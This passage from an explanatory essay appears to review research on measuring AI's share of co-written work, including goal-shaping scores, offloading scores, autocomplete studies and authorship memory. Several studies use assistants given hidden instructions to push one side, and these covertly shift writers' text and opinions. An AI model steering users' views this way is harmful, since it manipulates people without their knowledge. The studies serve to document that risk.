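Suppose an applicant asks for a one-page list of aims for a study of sleep loss in nurses. The AI proposes requiring the study to follow the nurses for a year, and writes a draft. After reading it, the applicant decides to recruit only nurses who work nights. The shaping scores might look like this.

| Requirement | Applicant | AI |
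|---|---|---|
| Fit on one page | 5 | 0 |
| Follow the nurses for a year | 2 | 5 |
| Recruit only night-shift nurses | 5 | 0 |

The applicant gets 2 points in the second row because the original request led the AI to its proposal. The AI's share of the shaping is 5 out of 17, or 29%. The AI's draft also influenced the third requirement, but drafting counts as execution. If it counted as shaping, with a score of, say, 3, the AI's share would be 8 out of 20, or 40%.

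Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from five chatbot services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11–26% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and for 96–99% of the execution. It rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to specific requirements, especially in technical work.

The AI's share is larger if we simply count who introduced each requirement in the same kind of log. By that count, it was 33% in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. When a user's broad request leads the AI to a specific requirement, the user gets some credit in the scores but none in the count.

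Many of the users' requirements also came from reading what the AI had produced. Kim and colleagues checked 30 user requirements that the AI had influenced indirectly, and 18 of them came after a draft, a plan or other material from the AI. The conversations involved models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the percentages may differ for current models.

### When the user is vague

To see what changes the share of requirements an AI introduces, Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. With ordinary instructions, the assistant's share was 30.65%. It rose to 69.64% when the simulated user played someone who was unsure what they wanted and gave only hints, and to 51.47% when the user asked open questions and invited the assistant to take the next step.

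In one session, the vague user mentioned two mathematical problems that "might be relevant" to a review of related research. The assistant then decided, among other things, that the review had to be a single narrative without subheadings.

The effect's direction is clear, but its size is less certain. The assistant's share rose by 32 points in sessions where it had to send a message before each action, and by 18 points where it could act without one. Both rises are smaller than the 39 points for all sessions combined, so part of that figure probably reflects a change in how many requirements each kind of session contributed. The users were also simulated, and real people may be vague in different ways.

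An applicant's measured share therefore depends on how they write instructions. Someone who knows exactly what they want, but trusts the AI to work out the details, will score lower than someone who spells everything out. An applicant could raise their share by stating every passing preference as a firm requirement, but this wouldn't necessarily improve the proposal. In the simulations, the number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

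The AI's share also depends on how much it explains. Assistants that had to send a message before each action contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants that could act silently. The gap was similar in real logs, where AI agents (which carry out tasks with software tools) introduced 5–18% of requirements and chatbots introduced 33–47%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace counts only stated requirements, so an agent that makes just as many decisions without stating them would score lower. Twelve researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) used coding agents daily or almost daily, some for runs of more than 19 hours. They reported that their written plans didn't fully specify the choices the agents made. Some of those choices may appear only in the finished code.

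### The same record, two grades

Kim and colleagues also asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the AI conversations of two students who had both originally received 100 points on the same assignment. The evaluators read the raw logs, rated each student's reliance on the AI from 1 to 5, and said what grade they would give. They then rated and graded the students again using CoTrace's analysis.

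| | Reliance rating, before and after CoTrace | Grade, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator, student A | 5, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| First evaluator, student B | 1, then 2 | 100, then 100 |
| Second evaluator, student A | 4, then 3 | 100, then 100 |
| Second evaluator, student B | 3, then 2 | 100, then 100 |

Both evaluators said that CoTrace made the logs faster to assess. They came to agree about how much student B had relied on the AI, but disagreed more than before about student A. The first evaluator gave student A zero because the AI had completed the assignment. The second thought that both students had shaped the goals more than was apparent from the raw logs, and did not change either grade.

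Two evaluators are far too few to show how often graders would disagree. But both saw that student A had used the AI to write the code, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about the facts. They needed a rule about whether the assignment was supposed to test writing code, and they couldn't have found that rule in any log.

Ye makes a similar argument about traces in general. A trace can show that an AI took part, but whether this should reduce someone's credit depends on the norms of the setting. Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgements a person must be able to defend. A funder could, for instance, ask the applicant to defend the decision to recruit only night-shift nurses. The funder wouldn't need a record of every prompt. However, this would test whether the applicant understands the decision now, not whether they thought of it.

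### How much work the AI saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use logs to estimate how much of the mental work a person handed to an AI. Their measure is:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the person took with the AI, and m is the estimated number they would have needed without it. A program records the screen, keystrokes and mouse clicks, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "review the page layout in the browser". Another model picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average user would have taken to reach the same point unaided.

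In one recorded session, a developer accepted an AI's changes to make a web page fit on a phone. The model replaced this single step with nine, which included finding the right files, editing the layout and testing it at several screen sizes. In another session, it put seven steps in place of a request for help with a recipe search.

Suppose a developer's session has 20 steps, 3 of which involve AI, and the model replaces these with 9, 7 and 2 human steps. Without AI, the developer would have needed the other 17 steps plus these 18, or 35 in all. The score is (35 − 20) / 35, or 43%.

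To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a recipe finder, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.018).

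Padmakumar and colleagues also estimated the fraction of the final code that came from the AI. It averaged 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group, but varied so much between developers that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). They conclude that the offloading score is more sensitive than this measure. That may be right, but these p-values are weak evidence for it. The AI's share of the code also differed in the expected direction, and was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group. With 20 developers in each group, both measures could have fallen on the same side of the usual 0.05 threshold if a few sessions had gone differently.

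### Different shares for the same sessions

The study is more informative about how much the choice of measure matters, because all of these figures describe the AI's part in the same 40 sessions.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated steps saved | 45% | 31% |
| Final code attributed to the AI | 15% | 5% |
| Steps that involved AI | 16% | 10% |

Subtracting these from 100% to get a human share would credit the developers in the one-hour group with 55%, 85% or 84% of the work. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Accepting an AI's changes to a layout is one step out of many, but it may save nine other steps and add only a few lines of code. The figures for the AI's share of the code are also low because they include only lines that the researchers' software could confidently attribute to the AI.

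The offloading score can fall even when the AI does the same amount of work. In the worked example, if the developer had more time and spent 10 more steps testing the application by hand, the score would fall from 43% to 33%. Something like this may have happened in the study. The two groups averaged almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the four-hour group took more steps without AI (157, compared with 132).

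The score also doesn't separate thinking from routine work. Padmakumar and colleagues labelled each use of AI by its purpose. Planning made up 40% of uses in the four-hour group and 33% in the one-hour group, yet the four-hour developers had lower scores. They were also less likely to reuse the AI's output directly (12% of uses, compared with 26%). A single percentage doesn't show that the one-hour group handed over more of the execution while the four-hour group consulted the AI more about what to do.

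CoTrace has the same difficulty with importance, because it adds up the scores without weighting the requirements. The one-page limit in the proposal example counts as much as the choice of which nurses to study. If the AI had also introduced five formatting rules, each with a score of 5, its share would have risen from 29% to 71%. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also reporting overall goals, smaller goals and requirements separately. They describe their scores as estimates to inform human judgement, not as true measures of responsibility.

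### Can language models keep the accounts?

Both methods depend on language models to read the logs correctly. One of the CoTrace researchers checked more than 160 items from each of its three labelling stages and accepted 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels. Ten people who reviewed analyses of their own conversations gave average agreement ratings above 4 out of 5.

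These are good results, but the researcher checked only the items that the models had extracted, so the percentages don't show how many requirements the models missed. Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the AI had derived a specific requirement from it, but the labelling model gave the user the main credit.

Kim and colleagues tested how much labelling errors matter by corrupting the labels at random. With errors in 30% of them, the AI's average share of goal shaping changed by less than one percentage point. Careless mistakes therefore have little effect on the average, because they tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations. They may not cancel out for an applicant with a single conversation, and the test doesn't rule out a consistent bias towards users.

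The results also depend on the model used. Kim and colleagues mainly used GPT-5.2. When they gave the same actions to other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's requirements overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70%, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, overlapped by only 28%. The small model found 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77% of them to the AI, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

The models' results were more consistent when they ranked users by how much each had shaped the conversation. The correlation between GPT-5.2's ranking and Claude's was 0.84, but for this test the researchers gave every model GPT-5.2's list of requirements. A teacher could probably use CoTrace to find the students who had delegated most, but any fixed limit would depend on the model, as with the score based on prompts.

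The offloading score depends heavily on the estimate of how many steps a person would have needed without AI. In the worked example, replacing the three AI steps with 9 human steps instead of 18 would cut the score from 43% to 23%. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 developers to rate the plausibility of replacements for steps in their own sessions. More than 85% of the replacements got at least 3 out of 5, and a little over 60% got a 4 or 5.

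Another test compared the model's replacement steps with recordings of people doing four short programming tasks. The model's steps resembled recordings of the same task more than recordings of other tasks. This shows that the steps reflected what each task involved, but the model could have listed twice as many steps as people need and still passed.

The score hardly changed when the researchers used a different model or reworded the steps. It fell, as expected, when they replaced some AI-assisted steps with the estimated human ones, but the formula practically guarantees that fall because the substitution raises n and leaves m about the same.

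The score can also change if the software divides some steps more finely than others. If it recorded the 17 unaided steps in the example as 34 smaller ones and left the rest alone, the score would drop to 29%, whereas splitting every step in two would leave the score the same. Padmakumar and colleagues tell the model to match the level of detail in the surrounding steps, but acknowledge that the steps may still vary in size.

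### Compared with whom?

Padmakumar and colleagues compare each developer with an average user. A senior developer might have fixed the phone layout in four steps, in which case the score greatly overstates the work the AI saved. Someone who had never written a web page might not have been able to fix it at all.

Eleven developers in the study had moderate to high scores but could still answer questions about how their application worked. Five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Without AI, these five might have had to spend hours learning or leave the feature out, and the formula doesn't account for either possibility.

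The researchers reply that a single session contains too little information to predict what a particular person would have done, so personal baselines would be very noisy. A general baseline also lets people use the same measure for different users. This is reasonable for comparing randomly assigned groups, since skilled and unskilled developers should be spread evenly between them, but it is harder to accept for an individual, whose score would depend on the ability of a hypothetical other person.

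### Decisions that leave no trace

A log can also leave out a person's thinking. One participant in the CoTrace study used the AI's travel plan as a template and picked from the options it offered. CoTrace gave the participant no credit for carrying out the plan. The participant agreed that this was true in a sense, but objected that "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

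CoTrace's rules make some omissions of this kind likely. They tell the model to leave out one-off decisions and anything tentative, so an applicant who writes "maybe we should focus on night-shift nurses" is not counted as setting a requirement. Without such rules, the model might treat every passing remark as a goal. But people often make important decisions in tentative language, or by deleting a paragraph without comment.

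The offloading score has a similar gap. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may think through a design before typing anything, and that the recording captures none of that thinking. An applicant may likewise spend a week discussing a study with colleagues and then type its design into a single prompt. Neither CoTrace nor the score based on prompts can show where the contents of that prompt came from.

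More complete recording might capture some of this, but it could also change how people work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plotania* that showing writers which contributions came from the AI made them more aware of its role, but also made them anxious about their identity and led them to use it less. DraftMarks records only with the writer's permission, partly because readers and reviewers raised privacy concerns. If a funder allowed the same choice, an applicant could leave out the conversation in which the AI suggested the study, and the log would begin with the applicant typing the idea.

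## How far do AI suggestions change what people write and believe?

A log may show that an applicant typed an idea, but not whether the applicant would have thought of it without the AI. As with the risk scores in court, researchers can estimate the average difference the AI's help makes by giving it to some people and not others.

In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) built an early tool for recording this kind of writing. Their editor offered five possible continuations from GPT-3, an early large language model, whenever a writer pressed the tab key. It recorded every insertion, deletion and cursor movement, every request for suggestions, and whether the writer accepted a suggestion or dismissed them all. It also saved the time and the state of the text at each step, so anyone can replay a session. The 63 writers in the study used it to write 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays.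 On average, they typed 72.6% of the final text themselves.

Lee and colleagues consider the amount of AI text a limited measure of what the AI contributed, because writers may find inspiration even in suggestions they dismiss. They looked for partial evidence of influence beyond the accepted words by tracking new names. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers later used 20% of these names themselves. In one story, a GPT-3 suggestion introduced "Dr. John", and the writer then had the main character shadow him at work. This method misses any idea that doesn't have a name. And since nobody in the study wrote without AI, we can't tell from the data what the writers would have written without it.

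### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, included such a comparison group. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI. The others, split into two groups, saw suggestions from GPT-3 about a second and a half after they paused typing. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model explain why social media is good for society to one group and why it is bad to the other. The model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

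Another 500 people then judged whether each sentence in the posts argued that social media was good or bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 towards its own side, compared with posts written without AI. This is half a standard deviation, which the researchers call a large effect. Having an assistant can't by itself explain this shift, because the two assistants moved the posts in opposite directions.

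Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. The effect was larger (0.38) among people who took less than 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Most people also did much of the writing. Participants typed 63% of the sentences without accepting any of the AI's words, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the AI.

The assistants changed what people believed less than what they wrote, so a funder or an employer can't assume that a co-written text shows how far its author's views have moved. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the supportive assistant answered that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without AI, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

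Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this study with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without AI, and another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. The second group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions, and their opinions shifted less, so the information in the arguments doesn't seem to account for the whole effect.

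The second experiment, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, was better designed to measure a change of mind because it recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Jakesch and colleagues had asked people only afterwards what they used to think, and even those answers differed somewhat between the groups. In the second experiment, people who wrote with a biased version of GPT-4 moved towards its position, while those who wrote without AI didn't move.

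All of these assistants pushed one side much harder than an ordinary assistant would. The researchers also measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so it isn't known whether the shifts last. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use ordinary assistants repeatedly, so even a weak bias could have more effect over time than a single session suggests.

Writers don't always take on an assistant's leanings. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Baumler and Daumé III in which co-written stories still followed stereotypes when the AI suggested words that went against them. Those suggestions were single words, whereas the suggestions about standardised testing were about 24 words long, enough to contain an argument. *Contaminated Collaboration* also describes a laboratory experiment on career plans in which three groups write with no assistant, a neutral one or a gender-biased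 one. The neutral assistant helps separate the effect of the bias from the effect of having any assistant.

### Whether writers noticed

Most writers in these experiments didn't notice the bias. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 10% of the participants the assistant agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Only about a third of the participants it agreed with and a fifth of those it disagreed with believed that it had inspired or changed their argument. In the later experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

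In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, although the researchers had expected both to protect people.

The experiments don't show why the warnings failed. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The AI's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. If so, a warning could make someone distrust the assistant without making them forget its arguments.

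### Do people who write with AI write alike?

An assistant that doesn't promote a particular opinion may still lead many writers to the same ideas. Padmakumar and He (2023) tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* with 38 experienced writers and the CoAuthor editor. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics, one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback. They collected 300 essays on ten topics, with ten essays per topic for each way of writing.

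To measure how similar the essays were, they had a language model summarise each one as a list of main points. An essay's score is the average overlap between its list and the lists for the nine other essays written on the same topic in the same way.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with the newer models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It analyses essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence. The two studies use different scales, so the scores in this table can be compared only within each study.

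| Study | Way of writing | Similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Alone | 0.154 |
| | With GPT-3 | 0.158 |
| | With InstructGPT | 0.166 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Alone | 0.735 |
| | With one assistant | 0.748 |
| | With two assistants | 0.737 |

InstructGPT and the single assistant both made essays more alike, by a small but statistically significant amount. The small rise with GPT-3 could be due to chance. Yet GPT-3 wrote slightly more of its essays (36%) than InstructGPT did (32%), so measuring the AI's share by word count can miss whether a model pulls writers towards common ideas.

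Kumar and colleagues suggest that using two assistants may prevent the loss of variety, but the evidence for this is weaker because the direct comparison between one assistant and two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065). One assistant improved essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and two improved it by 0.23. A person can therefore benefit from an assistant that makes a whole group's work less varied. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser also found that AI-generated ideas made individual short stories better but more similar to one another.

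How people use the AI may also matter. In a randomised trial described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on AI formed a tight cluster, separate from essays by people without access to it. Essays by people who only asked the AI for advice, or used it like a search engine, were closer to those written without access. But heavy and light users may have differed in other ways.

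AI suggestions can also make people write more in the style of one culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the US wrote about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some alone and others with short suggestions from GPT-4o. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. With the AI, Indian participants wrote more like Americans and described even their own food and festivals in a more Western way. The AI supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The Indian participants edited accepted suggestions in slightly more of their essays than the Americans did, but this didn't remove the Western influence.

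The evidence from real grant proposals is correlational. *The Rise of Large Language Models* reports that proposals with more AI use tended to be more similar to recently funded work. Among US National Science Foundation awards, those at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those at the 25th. The difference was about 4 points for National Institutes of Health awards.

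### Influence without accepted words

Padmakumar and He conclude that the extra similarity came from the AI's text and that the writers' own contributions hardly changed. People who had an assistant repeated common phrases no more often in the text they typed themselves. The points that came from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3, but the writers' own points were equally varied with either model.

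Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't generally true, and that finding the text an AI supplied may not be a good way to measure its influence. Their assistants only commented on a draft, in at most 50 words at a time, and inserted nothing into it. The essays still became more alike, and unless people copied a lot from the comments, this happened through words that the writers typed.

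To see how this can happen, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying their sessions. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Two participants rejected suggestions they disagreed with but wrote arguments against them, so the AI still influenced what they wrote about.

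Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and addiction. For each suggestion a person saw on a topic, the final post contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, about 2 of which the person had typed themselves. A count of accepted words would therefore miss over 40% of the extra text.

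The AI may not have caused all of this extra text, because the model continues whatever the writer has started. Someone who brings up cyberbullying and pauses will probably see a suggestion about it, and may then write more about it, as they would have done anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The differences between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence of the AI's effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, while those with the supportive assistant wrote more about global connections.

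These results don't necessarily contradict Padmakumar and He's. A suggestion can change what someone writes about without making their wording more like other people's, especially if the writer argues against the suggestion. Padmakumar and He also compared the writers' own points only between the two AI groups. They didn't compare them with the points in essays written alone, because the writers' own points in a co-written essay are only part of it. If both models had changed those points to the same extent, this comparison wouldn't have shown it.

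AI suggestions can also shift the opinions of people who accept none of them. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, about 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, and their opinions still moved towards the AI's. This group is hard to compare with the people who wrote without AI, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the average person. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant. Those who refused every suggestion therefore probably disagreed with the AI more to begin with, so the comparison may understate how far their opinions moved.

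Not every rejected suggestion should count as an influence, though. Agarwal and colleagues' participants were shown 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3% of them. They dismissed more than two-thirds of the rest within half a second, almost always by continuing to type, and may not have read them.

### Two errors in counting accepted words

In the earlier proposal about sleep loss, the AI suggested following the nurses for a year. Suppose the applicant rejects the suggestion and writes a paragraph explaining why six weeks is enough. Counting accepted words would give the AI no credit for that paragraph, but the applicant might not have thought to defend the length of the study without the suggestion.

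The opposite error occurs when the AI suggests what the applicant was about to type. If the applicant writes "All participants will give" and accepts "written informed consent before the study begins", the count attributes seven words to the AI that the applicant would have written anyway. This may be common, because people accept more suggestions from an assistant that agrees with them. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said the AI's text was along the lines of what they were already thinking. A high acceptance rate is therefore as ambiguous as a loan officer's high rate of agreement with the AI.

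The two errors can even cancel out. These invented figures are for a 1,000-word section of the proposal.

| Words | What the log shows | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Accepted from the AI | The applicant would have typed much the same |
| 100 | Accepted from the AI | They wouldn't be there |
| 200 | Typed by the applicant after rejecting suggestions | They wouldn't be there |
| 500 | Typed by the applicant | The applicant would have typed much the same |

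The log shows that the AI supplied 300 words, or 30%. Without the AI, 300 words would also have been different, but only 100 words are in both groups, so the totals match only by coincidence. A second applicant might accept 300 words of standard phrases and ignore every other suggestion. The count would again be 30%, although the AI had changed almost nothing.

Neither figure includes what the applicant left out. Several people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that suggestions interrupted their thinking, and one thought less about the benefits of social media after reading a critical suggestion. Similarly, an applicant might have been about to propose a better way to measure sleep when a suggestion appeared, and never returned to the idea, which would then appear in neither the proposal nor the log.

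Because AI suggestions can also shift opinions, an applicant who accepts the year-long study and writes a justification for it may come to believe that it is the best design. They could then sincerely defend it to a funder as their own view, even though the AI suggested it. The experiments tested opinions on public issues, so it is uncertain how often this happens with research plans.

### From the average to one text

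Like the bail trial, these experiments can show that the AI changed a group's writing or opinions on average, but not which people it changed. The 10-point rise in favourable opinions of social media is a net figure, and the interviews suggest that the supportive assistant may have put some people off while persuading others.

Identifying the sentences that changed is just as hard. People who wrote without AI argued that social media was bad in 38% of their sentences, so a critical sentence in a post written with the critical assistant might have been there anyway, even if the log shows that the writer accepted it from the AI.

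Similarity is even harder to attribute to AI in a single text, because the score depends on what other people wrote. An applicant who has never used AI could score high because the topic is popular. If a funder ran a trial and found that an assistant made proposals more alike, it could reconsider recommending that assistant to applicants, but it couldn't conclude that the AI made a particular applicant's proposal resemble the others.

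## Do people know how much they contributed?

A funder that can't tell from the text or the log how much of a proposal is the applicant's own work could ask the applicant. Asking takes little effort, and only the applicant can report an idea they had before opening the chat window. But the answer is useful only if applicants know how much they contributed and report it honestly.

### Claims that add up to more than 100%

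John Lennon said he wrote about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney put his own share of the song at 80%. Schroeder (2017) points out in *Who's Really Doing the Work?* that these claims add up to 150%.

Psychologists have studied people's estimates of their share of joint work since 1979, when Ross and Sicoly asked married couples how much each spouse did around the house. The two spouses' claims added up to 103% on average. Spouses also overestimated their share of starting arguments and making a mess, so they weren't only trying to look good. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) asked researchers what percentage of the work they had done on psychology papers with three to six authors. The claims for a paper added up to 140% on average.

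Schroeder's main explanation is that people notice and remember their own work more easily than other people's, and tend to lump their colleagues together as "the others". Authors claimed less when they first considered what each co-author had done.

Some of the excess might come from how people interpret the question. An author may reason that the paper would have been much worse without them. Two co-authors can both be right about that, just as the applicant and the AI in the invented proposal each added 50 points or more to a gain of 70. Schroeder describes a task that avoids this problem because the contributions simply add up. In random teams of three or six, 339 museum visitors squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as they could in a minute. Their claims added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. So people over-claim even when there is nothing to interpret,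 but by less than the co-authors did.

People may also exaggerate on purpose. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) had people work online in pairs and then report their contributions. Men and women overestimated equally when the experiment rewarded honest answers, but men exaggerated more than women when they could gain by exaggerating. Grant applicants usually have a reason to exaggerate too.

Researchers can detect over-claiming in a human team by adding up every member's claimed share and seeing whether the total exceeds 100%. An AI doesn't claim a share unless somebody asks it to, and its answer would also need checking. If an applicant claims 80% of a proposal when the right figure is 50%, and the AI has made no claim, the total doesn't reveal the mistake.

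The funder could ask applicants to list what the AI did before estimating their own share, since a similar exercise worked for co-authors. This may have a drawback, because Caruso and colleagues found that people who had contributed a lot to a group were less satisfied, and less keen to work with it again, after thinking about what the others had done.

### Signing what the AI wrote

People may also know that an AI wrote a text and still sign it. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to post on a website four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard alone, changed up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft for another, chose a third from three GPT-3 drafts, and posted the last exactly as GPT-3 wrote it. They marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

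Most of the 30 participants said the text of the three postcards that GPT-3 had drafted should belong to the AI, yet only six or seven mentioned the AI in the author field of any given postcard. Editing a draft made participants feel more in control than just receiving one, but it didn't clearly change whose text they thought it was.

That field was blank, so participants had to think of naming the AI themselves. A second study, with 96 people, offered a menu of possible authors that included "AI" and "GPT-3". In that study, 71 people (74%) named the AI as an author of a postcard they had received ready-made, compared with 7 of 30 (23%) in the first study. The two studies differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the form's design matters a great deal. A funder that provides an empty box for disclosing AI use may learn about much less of it than one that provides a checklist.

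The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a person, but their counts are weak evidence for this. They report a test statistic of 31.92 for the difference, but counts of 71 and 79 out of the same 96 people can't produce a value above 8, so the test must rest on some other count.

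In the first study, 17 of the 30 participants thought people shouldn't have to disclose AI help. Several participants across the two studies called the AI a tool, and one pointed out that nobody credits Word or Google Docs. They seem to think the name on a postcard shows who is sending it, regardless of who wrote the text. The researchers ran both studies in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and a postcard matters less than a grant, so the percentages may be quite different for applicants now.

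### Remembering whose idea it was

An honest applicant may also have forgotten which parts were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person wrote down 40 ideas of a few words each, thinking of half themselves and copying the other half from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, with the chatbot's help for half of them. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had come from them or the AI and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, two questions they could each get right half the time by guessing.

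| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI supplied an idea and participants wrote it up, they later claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. An applicant who asks a model for ways to frame a study and then drafts the section divides the work the same way.

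People also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with 36% of their own ideas when the AI had helped write the sentence. This suggests that they often judged an idea's source from the sentence, which was all they could see. Well over half said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length. Such clues lead to the right answer when the idea and the sentence have the same source, so the 92.4% in the top row doesn't necessarily mean that people remembered those ideas well. In Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model, which separates memory from guessing, people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised.

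These errors could badly distort a self-reported share. Suppose a proposal contains 20 ideas, 10 from the applicant and 10 from the AI, and the applicant remembers them as well as the participants did.

| | Applicant's own ideas claimed | AI's ideas claimed | Share the applicant reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant writes everything up | 9.2 of 10 | 6.2 of 10 | 77% |
| AI helps write everything up | 6.4 of 10 | 2.1 of 10 | 42% |

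The true share of ideas is 50% in both cases. The funder asked about ideas, but the answer depends mostly on who wrote the sentences.

Asking applicants how sure they are wouldn't help much. When the idea and the sentence had different sources, people rated their confidence about the idea at around 80 out of 100, only 5 points lower than when they had done everything themselves. In these mixed cases, they were no more confident when right than when wrong.

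Forty ideas of a few words each are easy to confuse, and an applicant would probably better remember where their main hypothesis came from. But a proposal also contains dozens of smaller choices, such as how long to follow the nurses in the sleep study, and a funder might not ask about them until months later.

### Showing people their own logs

If memory is the problem, a log might correct it. Kim and colleagues tried this with 10 frequent AI users, who each planned a trip with a language model. The participants rated their own contribution and the model's on five-point scales before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation.

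| Rating | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own goal shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's goal shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The largest average change was in how much of the execution people credited to themselves. The two figures in that row are the same size, so nobody raised this rating. Nine of the 10 people said they learned something about the collaboration from the analysis that they hadn't noticed.

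The results for goal shaping are less clear. Some participants said they were surprised by how many decisions the AI had made without being asked, but the average rating of the AI's goal shaping went down slightly. Individual ratings changed a lot in both directions, so the study doesn't show that people generally underestimate how much an AI shapes their goals.

It also doesn't show that the second ratings were more accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that participants may have anchored on the scores, moving their ratings towards a number because they had just seen it. They add that participants' comments suggest they also considered the requirements and explanations behind the scores. Even so, participants could have adopted CoTrace's definition of execution, which gives no credit for choosing between the AI's options, without learning anything new about what they had done. Researchers could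 test for anchoring by showing some people deliberately altered scores. If their ratings moved just as far, the log would explain little of the change.

### How other people divide credit and blame

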